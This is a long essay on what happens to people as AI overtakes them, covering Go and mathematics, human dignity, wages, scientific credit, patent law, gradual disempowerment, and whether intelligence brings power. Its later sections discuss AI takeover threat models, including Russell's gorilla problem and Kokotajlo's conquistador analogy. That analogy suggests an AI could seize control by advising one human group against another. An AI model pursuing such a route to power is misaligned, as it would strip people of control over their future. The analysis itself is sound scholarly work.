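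Lee had also been in a dispute with the Korean players' association since 2016, so AI may not have been his only reason for retiring. His position was also unusual, because he had spent most of his career at or near the top and cared about being there. AlphaGo changed much less for a professional ranked two-hundredth, who had always known that other players were out of reach.

Professional Go players made better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves were more often good ones. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports these findings from an analysis of more than 5.8 million professional moves between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after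 each human move with the chance after the move the program would have played.

The study had no comparison group of players cut off from AI, so it cannot prove that AI caused the improvement, though the timing makes it likely. It is also unclear how much of the novelty came from the players, since a move no human had played before could have been learned from a program. Even if play has improved, that doesn't show whether players still enjoy finding good moves. Lee (2024) wrote in *8 years later*, an article for Google, which owns AlphaGo's developer, that players around the world had used the program to look for new strategies and ideas. But he also said that learning Go from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet, according to Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

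Go had some protection that other pursuits lack, because it exists for people to play one another, and tournaments can exclude programs as marathons exclude bicycles. Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player when AlphaGo beat him in 2017, went on to win more international titles against people.

### Mathematicians after the results of 2026

Mathematicians overtaken by AI would lose opportunities that Go players kept, because a theorem needs to be proved only once. A Go player who loses to a machine can play another game, but if a machine proved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician who had spent twenty years on it could no longer be the first to prove it.

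Mathematicians have responded publicly to the Riemann proof by insisting on understanding, as Buzzard did, and De Toffoli and Duede even more strongly. They began to stress the part of mathematics that machines had not supplied after machines learned to prove theorems, which looks a lot like the reaction that Santoro and Monin measured. But many of them had held this view long before then. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the Fields medallist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that the number of theorems they prove is the wrong measure. He thought this explained the unease over the four-colour theorem, which two mathematicians had proved in 1976 with a long computer calculation. Few people seriously doubted the result, but they wanted to know why it held. Thurston wrote this three decades before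 a machine could compete, so the view cannot have been invented to excuse losing to one.

It may not protect mathematicians for long, though. If an AI system learns to explain proofs better than people do, mathematicians could understand more mathematics than ever without producing any of the proofs or explanations. They would be like keen students with an excellent teacher. Many people would enjoy that, but it is a different life from the one research mathematicians chose.

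### Worth that does not depend on rank

One answer is that human worth never rested on being the most intelligent. Immanuel Kant distinguished things that have a price, and can be replaced by something of equal value, from persons, who have dignity and cannot be replaced. Cosmos Institute's *What does it mean to be human now* explains that for Kant people have this status because they can act on principles they give themselves, an ability that measures of intelligence don't capture. A slow thinker who can do this has as much dignity as a genius. Unlike first place, dignity doesn't have to be taken from someone else, so a machine that qualified for it would not lower the standing of humans.

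The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion on theological grounds. *Antiqua et nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, warns that treating human and artificial intelligence as equivalent encourages people to value one another for the work they can do. It holds that a person's worth comes from being created in the image of God and does not depend on skills or achievements, so an unconscious person is worth no less than anyone else. Pope Leo XIV, elected that May, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now poses new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour.

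If dignity requires the ability to act on principles of one's own, as in Kant's version, then newborn babies and people with advanced dementia seem to lack it. The religious version easily includes them, but it gives anyone who does not share the belief no reason to accept that conclusion.

Many people have justified the way they treat pigs and cattle by saying that animals are less intelligent. If AI overtook humans, it would be inconsistent for these people to then say that rank in intelligence doesn't matter. A Kantian can consistently reply that moral status depends on passing a threshold, which humans pass and pigs do not, and that being far above it earns no extra status. But humans would then be relying on a more intelligent being to draw the threshold in the same place.

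Cambria and colleagues also deny that dignity requires cognitive supremacy. They base it instead on self-interpretation, ethical responsiveness and the courage to live without flattering illusions. But these are abilities too, and some people have much more of them than others. If a machine turned out to be better at them, the same problem would arise again. An account of dignity that is meant to survive our being overtaken should not rest on another ability at which machines could surpass us.

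### Achievement and purpose

A person can have full dignity and still have nothing worthwhile to do. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomed the end of most paid work but worried that automation threatens achievement. On a common philosophical account, which Gwen Bradford developed, you achieve something when you bring it about by your own competence through a difficult process. If a machine makes the diagnosis and a doctor approves it, the patient gets well but the doctor has achieved very little. Danaher proposed that people pursue achievement in games and other settings with voluntary obstacles.

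Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology has solved every practical problem. People there have lost their jobs, and much of what they did outside work is no longer necessary either. A pill could keep them fit without exercise, a device could give them knowledge without study, and a robot might look after their children better than they do. Bostrom calls this deep redundancy. He still thinks such lives could be very good, because people would have pleasure, rich experience, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes they set themselves or take from their culture.

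The obvious reply to Danaher is that hardly anyone has ever been the best at anything. Finishing a first marathon in five hours is an achievement because of how hard it was for that runner, even though thousands of people could run it in half the time and a car could cover the distance faster still. People who learn the violin at sixty do not usually quit when they hear a master's recording.

This reply covers personal achievements, but Danaher's point is mainly about contributions. A scientist working on a cancer drug wants patients to live, and the difficulty of the work is only an obstacle. If a machine would have found the drug a week sooner, the scientist's effort made no difference to anyone, and the challenge of the work is little comfort. So most people care less about whether humans are first than about whether anyone still needs what they do. Humans could lose first place and remain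 useful for a long time, and professionals still beat AI agents at most freelance projects.

The value of some contributions also depends on who makes them. A machine may write a better letter of condolence than you can, but your friend wanted to hear from you. The same is true of an apology, or of keeping a promise. Milanova and Wang's result suggests that people care who did the work even when it is a slogan written by a stranger. How far this preference protects human purpose depends on whether it lasts, and people who grow up with capable machines may not share it.

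### The case against the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) rejects the premise that machines are on course to surpass humans. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes an exchange with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns that people may lose control of superhuman AI. She asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster, and said, "Aren't *we* more than that?" She argues that the most ordinary human does vastly more than the most powerful AI system, and that calling the system superhuman teaches people to think of themselves as slow computers.

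Vallor is right that being better at solving problems doesn't make a system a better or fuller version of a person, but "superhuman" rarely means that. A superhuman Go program beats every human at Go, and nobody takes this to imply that it has a richer inner life. Bengio is warning about what superhuman systems could do, and a system with no experiences could still be very hard to control. Vallor agrees that society urgently needs to govern AI better, so much of their disagreement is about vocabulary. Some of Vallor's description is also out of date, since AI systems in 2024 mostly answered people's questions, while agents now work for hours on their own.

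Still, how people think about machines may affect how they think about one another. Monti et al. (2026) argue that seeing machines as human and seeing humans as things are closely linked. *AI-induced dehumanization* tested a similar idea in experiments. When an AI system had social and emotional skills, people credited it with something like a human mind, though a less human one than a person's. They then judged real people, particularly employees, as less human too, closer to the machine's level, and were more willing to mistreat them. When the system had abilities that no human has, people seemed more human in comparison.

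These experiments support Vallor's fear that AI can make people think less of one another, but they point to a different source of danger. Seth observes that we identify with language models far more readily than with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, although both do things that no person can. A chatbot that listens sympathetically may do more to lower people's opinion of call centre staff than a program that proves theorems nobody can read.

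## What would change in work, expertise, law and politics

Employers, universities, courts and governments developed their rules when only people could do hard intellectual work. A company that wanted a contract drafted had to pay someone enough to live on, and a country that wanted engineers had to educate its children. AI that matched human intelligence would remove the need for a person in such work. The effect on wages is the easiest to calculate.

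### Wages when a machine can do the job

Economists who doubt that machines will make people unemployable often appeal to comparative advantage, a principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the better party's time is limited.

Suppose an AI system running on one chip can draft 60 contracts or handle 20 customer calls an hour, while a person can draft one contract or handle five calls. The AI is better at both jobs, but its lead is much larger in contracts. If the person spends an hour on calls, the chip is free for a quarter of an hour and can draft 15 more contracts, while the person would have drafted only one in that hour. So as long as chips are scarce, it makes sense to employ the person to answer calls.

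But the chip could have handled those five calls in a quarter of an hour. If it rents for \$4 an hour, the calls would cost \$1, so no employer who only wants them answered will pay a person more than \$1 an hour. The person would have a job but could not live on the wage. If demand for chips pushed the rent up to \$80 an hour, an employer would pay a person up to \$20 an hour.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds a model of a whole economy on this idea. Restrepo is a Yale economist who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power will keep growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck, which means that it has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Other work, such as crafts or hospitality, is supplementary,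 and the economy can grow without more of it. Computers end up doing all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, because otherwise the number of workers would limit growth. The wage of people with skill $s$ then settles at

$$W(s) = A \times \mathrm{CEU}(s)$$

Here $\mathrm{CEU}(s)$, for "compute-equivalent units", is the computing power needed to replace these people in the most computationally demanding work they do. $A$ is the value of what one more unit of computing power produces. For the person answering calls, the CEU is a quarter of a chip, and $A$ is the rent on a whole chip. People in supplementary work that nobody automates earn less than the formula gives, because at a higher wage, automating their work would save money.

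In Restrepo's model, output grows with computing power but total wages do not, so workers' share of income shrinks toward zero. That share can be no larger than human brains' share of all computing power, brains and machines combined. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) cites an estimate that the world's AI hardware performed about $10^{22}$ operations per second in 2025. Eight billion brains at $10^{16}$ each, the low end of Restrepo's range, would perform $8 \times 10^{25}$. If AI could already do every job and its computing power doubled every year, workers' share would fall to at most half after 13 years and to about 1 per cent after 20. A tenfold error in the brain estimate would move these dates by just over three years.

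Workers could receive a smaller share of a much larger economy and still earn more. Restrepo proves that in a competitive economy, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. In principle, a typical group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If workers as a whole earned less than before AGI, this move would increase total output, so someone would take advantage of the gain.

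The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AI would also need land and electricity, and would have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo answers that AI would help to expand the supply of both, and that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise, but tenants who own no land would not receive the income from it. Even where the proof holds, it covers workers as a group, so a translator could lose everything while nurses gained. Comparative advantage may well keep people employable, but the theory does not guarantee any particular person a living wage.

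Wages may also fall with little warning. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), they stay high while labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop steeply to what capital would earn in the same tasks, which can happen before machines can do everything. Restrepo finds that how wages change depends on what limits automation. If chips are scarce, companies automate a job bit by bit and its workers have time to move. If chips are plentiful and only the software is missing, companies adopt a program as soon as it works, and pay in that occupation can fall at once. People whose work can't yet be automated may earn unusually high wages in the meantime.

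One objection is that customers will want people to do the work. Restrepo treats the human touch as something that enough computing power can outweigh, and asks whether you would keep a sick child from the best diagnosis because it came from a machine. He is probably right about medicine. But people go to a concert to hear someone play. If no amount of computing power can replace the performer, the ceiling on the performer's wage disappears, and pay can rise with the audience's income. It is hard to know how many people could make a living this way.

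*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* makes a different objection, based on the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more computation than mathematics, which they find hard. If some essential physical work takes enough computing power, people will keep doing it for a long time and keep earning a share of income. That share would last forever only if machines could never do the work or computing power stopped growing. For most workers, though, a forty-year delay would be as good as a permanent exemption. Robots in 2026 are far from matching people across a broad range of physical work.

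Expectations about AI may affect jobs before AI itself does. A student choosing a degree in 2026 has to guess what employers will pay for in 2030. If enough students expect AI to take over programming, there will be fewer new programmers, even if the students are wrong.

### Who gets believed, credited and trained

Scientists have always assumed that whoever produces a new result can explain it. That person gets the credit and often trains the students who will find the next result. The dispute over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026 began because a machine had produced the result and several groups of people had some claim to it.

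The method came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years using an outside force to make fluids break down. Buckmaster and Alpöge extended it to smooth forces, with extensive help from AI models. By 15 August they had a result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, according to Live Science. OpenAI began work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Its executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", Mills (2026) reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI announced its proof 12 hours after Buckmaster announced the Euler result, according to Quanta Magazine.

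Anyone can check the mathematics, because OpenAI published a version of the proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and verify that version, according to TNW's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. But Lean cannot check where an idea came from. Buckmaster wrote that the word "forced" was "a bright red flag" to him, because almost nobody else he knew of was working that way. OpenAI says it saw none of the pair's work before they released it, and Altman says the two approaches appear to be different.

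The pair had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said it had not looked at their data. It thought it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists what would settle the matter, including which products the two men used and whether OpenAI will release its agents' logs. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, so mathematicians have to trust the company about how the theorem was found, even though they no longer need to take an expert's word that it is true.

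Authorship became a subject of negotiation. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says one option the two sides discussed was making Buckmaster lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, though Buckmaster had not found that proof. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and says he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. Bubeck has apologised for asking Buckmaster why he would ruin his career. No independent inquiry has tested either account.

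Bubeck also says his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. If so, the people with the best claim to credit are outside OpenAI. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that the solution follows a strategy closely related to one that Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng had suggested. Córdoba told Scientific American that "we're a little bit in shock". The society also objected that only OpenAI can use the model. Mathematicians without access to it can lose a race to a company that can spend millions of dollars on a single problem and may also supply their tools. OpenAI says it will not claim the \$1 million prize.

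Mathematicians had tried to agree on rules a few months earlier. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, holds that proofs should impart understanding as well as certainty. Its recommendations include disclosing the use of tools, keeping responsibility for correctness and affirming "the humanity of authorship" (Math Scholar, *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026). The threats it names include convincing proofs with almost invisible errors (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). Formalising a proof in Lean largely removes that threat. The rule about authorship is harder to apply. It works when a person has contributed an idea, but if nobody has, a journal must either list no author or name whoever paid for the computing.

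Training may change most. Doctoral students learn research by solving small open problems, and a thesis shows other mathematicians what its author can do. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, notes that models now solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars of tokens. Like Thurston, he thinks the real product of mathematics is human understanding. If he is right, students should keep working on such problems even after a machine has solved them, as they already do with textbook exercises. But governments and universities pay for mathematicians partly because they want the theorems, and Collas's argument gives them less reason to pay for as many.

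### Inventors, authors and signatures

Patent law assumes that an invention starts as an idea in someone's mind. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler challenged this by naming an AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of a food container and a flashing light. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that the Patent Act's word "individual" means a human being. The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler in 2023. He lost a similar case about copyright in a picture, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in 2025. The court noted that the statute ties copyright to things like an author's lifespan and heirs, which a machine does not have.

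Thaler claimed that the machine had done everything, so the courts did not have to decide how much a person must contribute. In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office said that it regards AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, and applies the same test to inventions made with them as to other inventions. A person must have conceived the invention, meaning formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone an author, although arranging or altering the output can be.

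Patent rules that require a human inventor work as long as people do some of the inventing. If an AI system designs a drug and the chemist who asked for it had no idea what the molecule would be, nobody conceived the drug in the legal sense, so nobody can validly patent it. The company has a reason to exaggerate what the chemist did, and patent offices normally accept the applicant's word about who the inventor was. AI that matches human inventors could therefore lead companies to put false names on patents rather than file fewer of them.

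Whether the law should change depends on what patents are for. A machine doesn't need a reward to invent, but a company may not pay for clinical trials if rivals can copy the drug immediately. If machines make inventing very cheap, though, society has less reason to grant a twenty-year monopoly on each invention. Lawmakers could protect the expensive trials without falsely crediting a person with the invention.

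In other fields the law may let a machine do the work but require a human to approve it. A pilot scheme might, for example, let an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician would approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review those for the next 400 after they were issued, and then check a weekly sample.

Suppose the system makes a harmful mistake once in every 100 patients and the physician always spots it. The chance of seeing no mistake among the first 100 patients is $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, but among the first 500 it is below 1 per cent. So the pilot should reveal mistakes that are fairly common. But if a mistake happens once in 10,000 patients, the chance of seeing none among the first 500 is 95 per cent. Missing mistakes that rare is tolerable for acne cream, but it would not be for chemotherapy.

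The calculation also assumes that the physician knows better than the machine. If the machine were better, many of their disagreements would be the physician's mistakes, and overruling the machine would harm patients. Requiring a physician to sign off would still give patients someone to complain to or sue. But if the physician were liable for decisions they couldn't judge, they would be there only to take the blame, and it would be fairer to make the company liable.

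### Gradual disempowerment

Democratic politics rests on the idea that governments need the people they govern to serve as soldiers, pay taxes and cooperate with officials. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future as this need fades, even if no AI system tries to seize power. Companies and governments would replace people with machines, one function at a time, because machines were better or cheaper. Markets, states and culture would keep running but respond less and less to what people want.

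Workers are the clearest example of people who could lose bargaining power to AGI. Employers and governments listen to them now because strikes are expensive. Restrepo writes that if half of us stopped working today the economy would collapse, but that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". In that world, workers could gain little by striking.

Tax revenue would similarly shift from wages to capital income. Suppose a country's output is 100, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners of capital, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and capital income at 15. It collects 24, three-quarters of it from wages. AI then doubles output to 200, but workers now get only 40. The government collects 36, only a third of it from wages. It has more revenue than before, and depends much less on having a large, healthy and well-educated workforce.

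Revenue has still fallen from 24 to 18 per cent of output. If voters expect schools and hospitals to keep their old share of the larger economy, the government needs 48, which is 12 more than it collects. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) studies this problem in European welfare states and finds that automation can raise both output and tax revenue without easing the pressure on budgets, because that pressure depends heavily on how public services grow with the economy. Such a government would have more money than before but still be under pressure to cut services for people whose work it no longer needs.

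*Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the tokens that AI models process, compares this with states that depend on oil revenue. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in who rules. These two countries suggest that people can be fairly comfortable and still have hardly any political power. Norway also has a lot of oil and remains one of the most democratic countries, but it was a stable democracy before it found any.

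Consent depends partly on culture. In the past, a society weakened or died out if its beliefs led people to stop growing food or raising children. If machines did the necessary work, such beliefs could spread without making the society poorer. AI systems would also produce much of what people read and watch, and many people would have an AI companion, so machines would help shape what voters want.

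Each of these changes makes the others more likely. As owners of AI companies get richer, they can spend more on lobbying for laws that suit them. A government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has less reason to resist. Officials come to need AI advice to understand an economy that AI runs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that every decision that bypasses people leaves them less able to make the next one. In its account, people keep their votes and formal authority but lose the expertise to challenge AI decisions.

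National statistics show little sign of this, since wages still provide most people's income and a large part of tax revenue. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a related effect in how people use language models. It distinguishes relying on an AI system, which can be sensible, from being disempowered by it, for instance when someone ends up with a distorted picture of reality or value judgements that are not really their own. Competition connects this to Kulveit's argument, because if teams of people and AI systems outperform people working alone, they may win even when their work reflects human values less well.

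### Whether voters and owners would keep control

The usual reply is that people would still have legal power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can tax what AI systems earn. In the example above, a 50 per cent tax on capital income would raise 80, which is more than all the wages workers earned before AI. The money would therefore be available if its owners did not move it abroad. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people with no labour to withhold could get a government to collect the tax.

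*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* defends a stronger version of the reply. If machines earn no wages, all the income from their work goes to the people who own them. Those people will also be the customers for whatever culture the machines produce. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and if their AI systems give them truthful information, they will learn of any threat to their position in time to stop it. The essay therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few hands, which it argues is much more likely than everyone losing power.

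This is a good argument that some humans would keep control, as long as AI systems do what their owners intend. But people who own very little would still have most of the same reasons to worry, because it may not matter much to a retired bus driver, for example, whether a handful of billionaires or no human is in charge.

The essay also suggests that people can deal with the problems as they appear, since the problems by definition develop slowly. By then people would understand them better and could use AI to help. *Position* argues instead that governments must pass new taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Waiting makes sense if people's influence declines more slowly than their understanding improves. Norway's experience supports acting early, because its voters already controlled the government when the oil money arrived.

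In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios leave out how people would respond. In Kulveit's account, nearly every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides toward disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people have organised against technologies in the past, divided over them and changed their course. He expects that anticipating superintelligence will cause its own social upheaval, perhaps before the technology arrives. Students who avoid programming because they expect AI to take the jobs would be a mild example. Jedlička is right that people will probably fight back, but they may not win, and strikers have less to bargain with if machines can do their jobs.

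### Redesigning the institutions

Several proposals would replace the bargaining power of labour with ownership. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) reviews two of them. Giacomo Corneo proposes a public investment fund that buys shares in companies and distributes the returns, which avoids the very high income taxes that would otherwise be necessary. Julian Le Grand proposes universal basic capital, which gives every citizen a stake of their own. The difference matters politically because a government can stop paying a dividend from a fund it controls, but would have to confiscate people's own shares to end their income from them.

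Taxes are easier to introduce than ownership, but companies can avoid corporate income taxes by moving their profits and patents to another country, so some economists prefer to tax activity. One example is a tax on tokens, which applies when someone uses a model, wherever the developer books its profits. But tokens are a poor measure of work, because a better model may solve a problem in a tenth as many tokens as a worse one. The tax would therefore fall most heavily on inefficient systems and bring in less as the technology improved.

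Voting could change too. One chapter of *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence (2026)* describes democracy as a "living experiment" that societies constantly test and revise. Another calls for democratic oversight of algorithms and for teaching people to question them. These aims are sensible, but they do not restore the leverage that ordinary people used to have through strikes and taxes. Owning shares that nobody can easily take away would come closer to restoring it.

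*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that refusing to let a well-aligned AI govern could be a grave mistake, because humans are selfish and often incompetent, and nobody would let a ten-year-old make big decisions. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, found after moving to San Francisco that many people there regard handing power to AI as one of the better outcomes. She objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean afterwards, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the change. An AI's greater competence does not answer that objection. Patients let surgeons decide how to operate because they chose the surgeon and can refuse the next operation. Voters could reasonably give an AI system a great deal of authority on the same terms, but a permanent handover would take away their right to change their minds.

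## Whether greater intelligence brings power over others

Voters could lose control without ever agreeing to hand it over if a more intelligent machine were able to take it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares our position with that of gorillas to argue that such a machine could take control.

### The gorilla problem

About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. In a passage from his book *Human Compatible* (2019), which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes, Russell writes that gorillas now have essentially no future beyond what humans allow them. He calls it the gorilla problem whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Set out in steps, the argument is:

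1. Humans control what happens to gorillas.
2. They have this control because they are more intelligent.
3. Greater intelligence would give a machine the same kind of control over humans.
4. People will build machines much more intelligent than themselves.
5. So the future of humanity will depend on what those machines do.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) defines power as the ability to achieve your objectives whatever others want or do. By that definition, humans have a great deal of power over gorillas. Russell was still worried in February 2026, when he warned that technology companies were gambling with human survival (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

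If the argument is right, we would depend on the machines, but we would not necessarily go extinct. Mountain gorillas have recovered from roughly 600 in the late 1980s to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them. But the gorillas had no say in that decision, and people could reverse it. To conclude that machines would harm us, we also have to assume that their goals would conflict with our needs.

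An animal can outperform humans at some mental task and still be in our power, so Kelly's objection that intelligence is not a single scale does little to weaken the claim that greater intelligence brings power over others. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies to Kelly that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans and still survive only because we let them. His example is weak, because people matched the chimpanzee Ayumu after practising, but a squirrel's memory for acorns would illustrate the same point.

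### Whether intelligence explains human control

An unarmed person alone in a forest with a male gorilla has little power over it. For most of our history, humans were as clever as we are now but had little power over other large animals. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) estimates that 70,000 years ago there were perhaps a few hundred thousand humans, compared with more than eight billion today. The population grew at least ten-thousandfold while brain size stayed about the same. People gained power over the rest of nature by accumulating knowledge and working together in larger numbers.

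In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace raises objections to the usual case for catastrophe from AI. One is that human success does not come from individual intelligence, so a machine somewhat cleverer than any person would not gain power over humanity in the way that humanity gained power over gorillas.

But intelligence was necessary. Ants cooperate in colonies of millions and have never invented anything, and gorillas have had as long as we have to accumulate a culture but haven't done so. People could build on earlier discoveries because they could understand and teach them. So the premise that humans control gorillas because of human intelligence is partly true. Our kind of intelligence makes that control possible, but we took hundreds of thousands of years to gain control.

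A machine wouldn't need as long to gain power as early humans did, because it would start with advantages they had to build up. Developers train it on much of what humanity has written, and its owner can run thousands of copies that work together.

Humans also have advantages that gorillas lacked when we began to clear their forests. We have armies and police, we own the factories, and we can cut off a machine's electricity. To control us as we control gorillas, a machine would have to overcome humans acting together, not just be more intelligent than each of us separately.

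### The last other humans

Neanderthals are a closer comparison than gorillas because they were human. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 to about 40,000 years ago, which is longer than our own species has existed. Their brains were about as large as ours. *Neandertal Cold Adaptation* (2025) describes hearths in Catalonia with underground channels to feed air to the fire. Neanderthals also attached stone points to handles with birch tar, which has to be made without oxygen. Some archaeologists think the tar is evidence of very sophisticated knowledge of fire, but others disagree.

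It is less certain that Neanderthals could light a fire, since they may have collected it from wildfires. Even if they could not light one, this would be weak evidence of low intelligence. *Use it or lose it* (2025) notes that several groups of modern humans have lost the ability to make fire within the last few hundred years.

Neanderthals also had children with our ancestors. According to Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, geneticists have the genomes of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Geneticists also have comparable DNA from 16 Neanderthals who lived in the last 10,000 years or so of the species, but they have not found a recent modern human ancestor for any of them.

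Chance is an unlikely explanation. If recent mixed ancestry had been as common in Neanderthals as in those 13 modern humans, the probability of missing it in all 16 would be

$$\left(\frac{9}{13}\right)^{16} \approx 0.003$$

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because several of the Neanderthals came from one part of Belgium and are not independent samples. Perhaps the children of mixed couples usually grew up among modern humans. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues also mention that people may have preferred some partners to others, or that some mixed children may have been less healthy.

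It is still unclear why the Neanderthals disappeared, but recent genetic findings count against a gradual decline from inbreeding and harmful mutations as the main cause. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* (2026), by Bossoms Mesa and colleagues, found no increase in harmful mutations over time. The Neanderthals studied in northwestern Europe belonged to well-connected groups, and the best-preserved genome showed no sign of recent inbreeding. The last Neanderthals in Europe were genetically very similar, because most descended from a population that spread out from southwestern France about 65,000 years ago, and this low diversity may have made them vulnerable.

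They may not have needed to be inferior at anything to disappear. Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, calculate that small, repeated arrivals of modern humans could have replaced almost all Neanderthal genes in 10,000 to 30,000 years. A simplified version of the idea shows why. If newcomers make up a fraction $m$ of the population in each generation and everyone mixes freely, the Neanderthal share of ancestry after $n$ generations is

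$$(1 - m)^n$$

With 1 per cent newcomers and 25-year generations, this falls to 1.8 per cent after 10,000 years, even though neither group has any advantage.

DNA from late Neanderthals in Belgium and France counts against this explanation. After 5,000 years of such mixing, 87 per cent of a typical person's ancestry would be modern human, but these Neanderthals had no recent modern human ancestry. They overlapped with modern humans in northwestern Europe from about 47,000 years ago, so there was time for mixing to show in their DNA. Dilution may have happened elsewhere, but it doesn't seem to be how these Neanderthals disappeared.

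The idea of direct confrontations is also unsubstantiated, according to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025). The paper suggests that the mere presence of modern humans may have been enough, because two species that need the same things cannot share a uniform environment indefinitely.

Modern humans' replacement of the Neanderthals is weak evidence that intelligence brings power, because nobody has shown that Neanderthals were much less intelligent. It is better evidence that one kind of human can replace another over thousands of years, perhaps without anyone intending it. Modern humans probably had larger and better-connected populations, and machines that can be copied could also become very numerous.

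### Small forces that conquered large states

Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, used conquests within our own species as precedents for an AI takeover in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts. He was responding to the idea that an AI system would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined. His examples are:

- Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and within two and a half years had defeated an empire of several million people.
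- Francisco Pizarro, who arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the years up to 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He attributes the rest of the conquistadors' success to cunning in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had been taking ports along the African coast for more than a century, while the Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. He argues that an AI system could similarly win with a modest advantage, perhaps by advising one group of humans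 against another.

Historians give more weight to the Spaniards' local allies in the conquest of Mexico. In the Oxford University Press article *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* (2021), the historian Matthew Restall points out that less than 1 per cent of the people who attacked the Aztec capital in 1521 were Spanish. About a thousand Spaniards were present, so there must have been at least 100,000 others, many of them former subjects of the empire. Local people also served as guides and translators, the archaeologist David Carballo adds in another article for Oxford University Press (2021).

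These allies could leave when they liked. In late June 1521 the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, and tens of thousands of allied fighters went home. They came back in July, once the defenders were retreating. The Spaniards did not control Mexico even after the city fell, and Restall counts another 26 years of campaigns.

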